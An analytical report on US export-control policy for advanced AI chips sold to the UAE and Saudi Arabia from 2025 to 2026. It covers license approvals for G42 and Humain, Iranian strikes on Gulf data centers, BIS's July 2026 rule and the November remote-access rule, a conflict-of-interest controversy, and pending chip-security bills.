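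The Gulf states had not cut their ties to China. Lawfare points out that the UAE's TAMM government services platform ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, and that the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco had joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. Just Security suggests that if relations with Washington soured, Gulf governments could freeze their investments in the United States, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Washington could withhold future licenses. Its leverage is therefore greatest before the chips are delivered, and afterwards depends on how much the buyers want the next generation of chips.

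By mid-2026 there was little sign of independent frontier AI in the Gulf. Most new projects applied existing technology in fields such as banking and industry, and G42 had much less talent and capacity than the American cloud companies. The lack of frontier work may only reflect the fact that the chips had not arrived.

### Building abroad or at home

Democrats also objected that the Gulf would get data centers that companies would otherwise build in America. Eight Senate Democrats (2025), including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, told Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a May 19 letter that the orders would push American start-ups further back in the queue for chips. They noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out through 2025 and that even OpenAI was short of chips. Warner's group warned that America could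 become as reliant on the Middle East for AI as it was on Taiwan for semiconductors.

Some Republicans shared this concern. In July, Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the administration to restore the parts of the Diffusion Rule that discouraged companies from moving computing abroad. They agreed that the rule as a whole had been "overly complicated and burdensome", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). The issue was also awkward for the administration because Vice President JD Vance had promised in February that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States.

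On May 15, before these letters, Lutnick had said the deal would bring major investment in chips and data centers to both countries. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later promised that the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE, according to G42 (2025).

Who is right depends on whether American data center construction was limited by the supply of chips or by electricity and permits. If chips were scarce, each one sold to Abu Dhabi was one fewer for Texas. Otherwise, some chips would have sat in America waiting for a building, and the Gulf campus would increase the total number in use. There is evidence for both. The senators could point to Nvidia's backlog, while Egan said that power shortages and permitting were beginning to stall the American buildup.

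The Gulf's speed advantage was small. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. It also raises the concern that an easy option abroad would reduce pressure on Washington to fix its permitting and energy problems.

### Licenses and deliveries

Nearly two months after Trump's trip, the Commerce Department had not approved any of the shipments. In mid-July the Wall Street Journal reported that the department did not plan to approve any chips for G42, according to Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips to company*.

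Investment, as well as security, held up the exports. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalize its promised American investments before he approved the exports, and that the delay frustrated Huang and several administration officials. The first licenses, worth several billion dollars, came after the UAE made concrete plans for a matching investment, according to Arabian Business. In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that these licenses went to American companies with projects in the UAE, including Oracle. Microsoft, which received its licenses in September, said it had to meet "very strict conditions".

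On November 19 the department approved sales to the Gulf companies themselves. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, for a total of up to 70,000. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is ambiguous about whether the limit applies to each company or to both together: "Both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" chips. But Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from the department's emailed statement that it had approved up to 35,000 "each", and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) gives the same number for G42 alone.

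The 35,000 GB300 chips approved for each company would exceed the Diffusion Rule's old three-year national cap by about 60 percent, even if each counted only as much as the slower B200. The approvals were still small compared with the May announcements. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so each company had approval for roughly 70 megawatts. Humain had just announced plans with Nvidia for up to 600,000 chips over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

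The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these requirements and said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. In a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the select committee's senior Democrat, criticized the decision as "without guardrails or meaningful concessions". His criticism was too strong, since the approvals did carry conditions, but he had no way to check them and demanded a briefing.

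Humain announced its first shipment in late December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced a "first batch" for the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2026, according to SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). Neither Humain nor Al Otaiba said how many chips had arrived, so by mid-2026 the public record showed the maximum numbers authorized but not how many chips either company had received.

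The campus was also unfinished. In June 2026 the UAE Embassy promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership*. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI projects 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE by December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028, although its latest satellite image is from November 2025.

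### The Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, showed that data centers in the Gulf were vulnerable to military attack, a danger that had played little part in the debate. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in the first wave of retaliation. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE.

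Construction continued there, but the finances of building in the Gulf worsened. Just Security's analysts assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the capital invested each year. On those fairly mild assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The attacks also strengthened the Democrats' warning about dependence, because an American company that trained or ran its main models in Abu Dhabi could lose them in a missile strike.

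Sacks thought the war had proved him right. At a technology conference in Washington in March, he called the fear that chips sold to the UAE would end up in China "bogus". If Emirati data centers were serving China, he said, "I don't think they would be getting bombed right now by Iran." Combs reports the remark in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, alongside the previous week's Super Micro indictment.

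The inference is weak, because Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies to put pressure on Washington, and its choice of targets is no evidence of who rents computing power inside them. G42 had not yet announced its first delivery for the campus, so there had been little opportunity for the diversion critics feared. The strikes showed that Tehran saw the UAE as part of the American side, which helped the Emiratis in Washington. Helberg said the same week that the war had made the work of the AI partnership "even more meaningful".

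## License-free chips for the UAE and the response in Congress, July–December 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for chip sales to the UAE's largest buyers. That ended the slow case-by-case approvals of the previous year, and critics asked what Washington had received in return. In November BIS dealt with one of their main complaints by restricting how much computing power data centers anywhere can rent to Chinese companies. Three export control bills were still before Congress in December, and G42's license-free access was due to expire in April 2027.

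### What the July rule changed

BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, removed the UAE from Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) and added it to A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) pointed out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls.

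The move to A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned corporations;
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so a listed company cannot buy chips for an unlisted one. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), Squire Patton Boggs objected to press coverage that described controlled goods as simply license-free for the whole country.

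An order for advanced chips now depends heavily on who places it:

| Buyer | Requirement under the July rule |
|---|---|
| G42 or Core42, in the UAE | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| Listed American company, in the UAE | No license and no expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | License, with a promise of favorable review |
| Unlisted Emirati company | License, unless BIS adds the company to the list |
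| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | License |

An unlisted Emirati company can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which reviews ordinary license applications, has no stated role. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system left no room for debate within the administration over companies like G42, whose licenses had been contentious.

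The list sets no limit on the number of chips, and the entries for G42 and Core42 contain no security or reporting conditions. In November 2025, the department had approved the sale of up to 35,000 chips to G42, with conditions.

BIS did not explain why Saudi Arabia received no similar upgrade, but some of its reasons for favoring the UAE were specific to that country. The United States had made the UAE a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024, a status then shared only with India, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS also cited Emirati help in the Iran war. These differences may explain the decision, but they would not prevent a later Saudi upgrade. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become a template for other Gulf countries, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment.

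### G42's April 2027 deadline

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply to stay on the list. That date is 270 days after the rule took effect, but *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10.

Morgan Lewis noted that BIS had not defined what becoming a US company means. It could mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling most of the shares to Americans. G42 could open a headquarters in Texas while Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, kept control of the company. Even a sale of most of the shares might leave him in control if his shares carried extra votes.

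The condition appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. The regulation ends the authorization on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention American ownership. BIS could therefore extend G42's access without a change of ownership.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised more than the rule requires. According to Just Security, they said G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 was in talks about American majority ownership.

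The deadline gives Washington some leverage over those talks. But until April, G42 can buy as many chips as it can get, limited mainly by how quickly it can build data centers and how quickly Nvidia can supply the chips. If the authorization expired, new license-free shipments would stop, but G42 would keep the chips it had already installed.

### What Washington received in return

The administration mostly justified the rule as a reward for an ally. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the military partnership, Emirati support in the Iran war and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. In the rule itself, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noted that the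 bureau keeps an export control officer there.

The military arguments are strongest for the drones, satellites and other defense goods that the rule also covers, and have little bearing on whether G42 would rent computing power to a Chinese company. The UAE's export controls are more relevant, but BIS offered no figures on inspections, seizures or prosecutions to show how well those controls work.

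Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that the administration had abandoned oversight while asking for little in return. They saw no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. They also warned that the earlier limits on Chinese remote access had come from export licenses, which G42 no longer needed, and that Washington would have less legal authority to protect the weights of American models stored in the Gulf.

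Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes the controls that remained. Exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to a UAE company with a Chinese parent. BIS also kept its May 2025 restriction on training Chinese models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither restriction would have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Abu Dhabi to train an ordinary commercial model, so the warning about remote access was largely correct in July.

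Most Emirati companies still needed licenses, so the critics' broader claim that Washington had abandoned oversight was too strong. But BIS kept the license requirement mainly for smaller buyers. The imports planned in 2025 were reportedly all for G42 and American companies, and the list covers G42 and the main American cloud providers.

The rule mainly benefited buyers, who gained speed and certainty because they no longer had to wait for officials in Washington to approve licenses. It saved the government little paperwork. BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, a reduction it valued at $950.

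Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed the criticism, arguing that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary on it was "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company may well keep the security systems it built to meet the earlier license conditions, although the July rule does not require G42 to keep them. Morgan Lewis expects those systems to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region.

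In November the UAE publicly joined the United States, Israel, India, Qatar and five other countries in signing a declaration against the unauthorized transfer and misuse of AI technology, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. This commitment partly answers the complaint that Washington received no new promises, but it does not let BIS penalize G42 for violations, as BIS can when a company breaks license conditions.

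### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule corrupt. Her accusation concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff.

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for about half a billion dollars. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite reports that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Later that year MGX, which Tahnoon also oversees, used World Liberty's dollar-linked digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren, citing Trump's latest financial disclosure, put his windfall from the stake at $263 million.

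She demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler testify about the rule. Kessler was already due before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. At that hearing, Bill Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him whether he had discussed the UAE's chip controls with Witkoff, and Kessler declined to comment. Kessler also told Congress that day that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis.

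The administration did not address the charge directly. The Commerce Department did not immediately comment to Freifeld, and its announcement of the rule cited only defense, investment and technology security. Johnson (2026) reported in *Trumps' Crypto Firm Struck a Big Deal With UAE Royalty* that World Liberty denies that the stake created a conflict of interest.

CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced it. That does little to rule out influence, because a regulation would be unlikely to mention it. The payments create an obvious conflict of interest but do not prove that Trump or Witkoff changed the policy. The administration had been negotiating the chip sales openly since May 2025 and had other reasons to reward the UAE during the war.

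BIS's promise to review MGX's license applications favorably is harder to explain, because the agency gave no reason for singling out the company. MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has a plausible commercial interest in AI data centers. Internal records could show who asked for the promise and why.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad because BIS had long held that providing computing power was not an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

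On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this opening with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies or to companies based in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center operator also needs a license if it begins providing that much computing power to such companies after the chips arrive. Operators that already did so had until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

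The threshold is 12 million TPP, either at one data center or across several that are linked, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In chips, that comes to:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. A Chinese developer that stayed below the threshold could therefore run models or train small ones, but could not train a leading one in a reasonable time. It might rent more chips from several unconnected operators, but training a single model across them would be difficult.

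The rule applies to G42 even though G42 can buy chips without a license. BIS wrote it to cover data centers "wherever located" and placed it among the end-use restrictions that the July rule expressly left in force for listed companies. It therefore closes most of the gap that critics saw in July.

Some of the gap remains. BIS will consider license applications case by case instead of presuming denial, as it does for chip shipments to China. It also exempted commercial recommendation systems, so a data center in Abu Dhabi could still run the software that recommends videos to a Chinese social media company's users. Enforcement depends on operators identifying their customers. BIS now requires robust checks on customers' direct and indirect owners, which should make it harder to hide behind a shell company. But it did not restore the license conditions that would have let officials verify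 those checks at G42.

BIS also threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has more to lose from a downgrade than most countries because it just joined A:5.

The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had announced its rescission. The repeal removed the controls on exporting model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS had never enforced those controls, but their removal leaves critics' concern about weights in the Gulf unaddressed.

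The repeal also complicated the rules for unlisted Emirati companies. In July, BIS had kept their license requirement for the most powerful chips by relying on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it has now removed. BIS described its new controls on Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries as additions to the existing ones, which suggests it did not intend to exempt the Emirati companies from licensing.

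Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His statement did not mention the UAE.

The rule came at a difficult time for the Commerce Department and Nvidia. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that buys Nvidia chips. His departure removed a leading advocate of Gulf sales. Because the scandal involved a Singapore company, it is weak evidence about the conduct of Gulf companies. It probably did not cause the rule either, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that officials were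 already completing it. The article also suggests that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That attribution is unusual for an agency whose job is to write export controls.

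### Three bills and a new Congress

Supporters of tighter controls proposed adding three bills to the annual defense act. The bills would affect Gulf buyers in different ways, and none is aimed at the July rule.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export, even to buyers that need no license. BIS could then learn without sending an inspector that a server had left Abu Dhabi, which would restore some of the oversight it gave up in July. Location checks would not reveal remote access, so the bill would complement the November rule.

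The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among those adversaries, so the act would not give Congress that power over an order by G42 or Humain.

The MATCH Act would press allies to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. It would affect Gulf buyers only indirectly. If the bill reduced Huawei's output, the company would have fewer chips to offer them, which would weaken the argument that refusing to sell American chips to the Gulf states would drive them to China.

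All three were still proposals in early December. Any that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may affect the UAE sooner than the bills do. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of the administration's handling of chip diversion. The party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, which can subpoena the records and witnesses that Warren and Keating could only request in July. The new Congress will have about three months to question officials about MGX and World Liberty before BIS must decide whether G42 keeps its license-free access.
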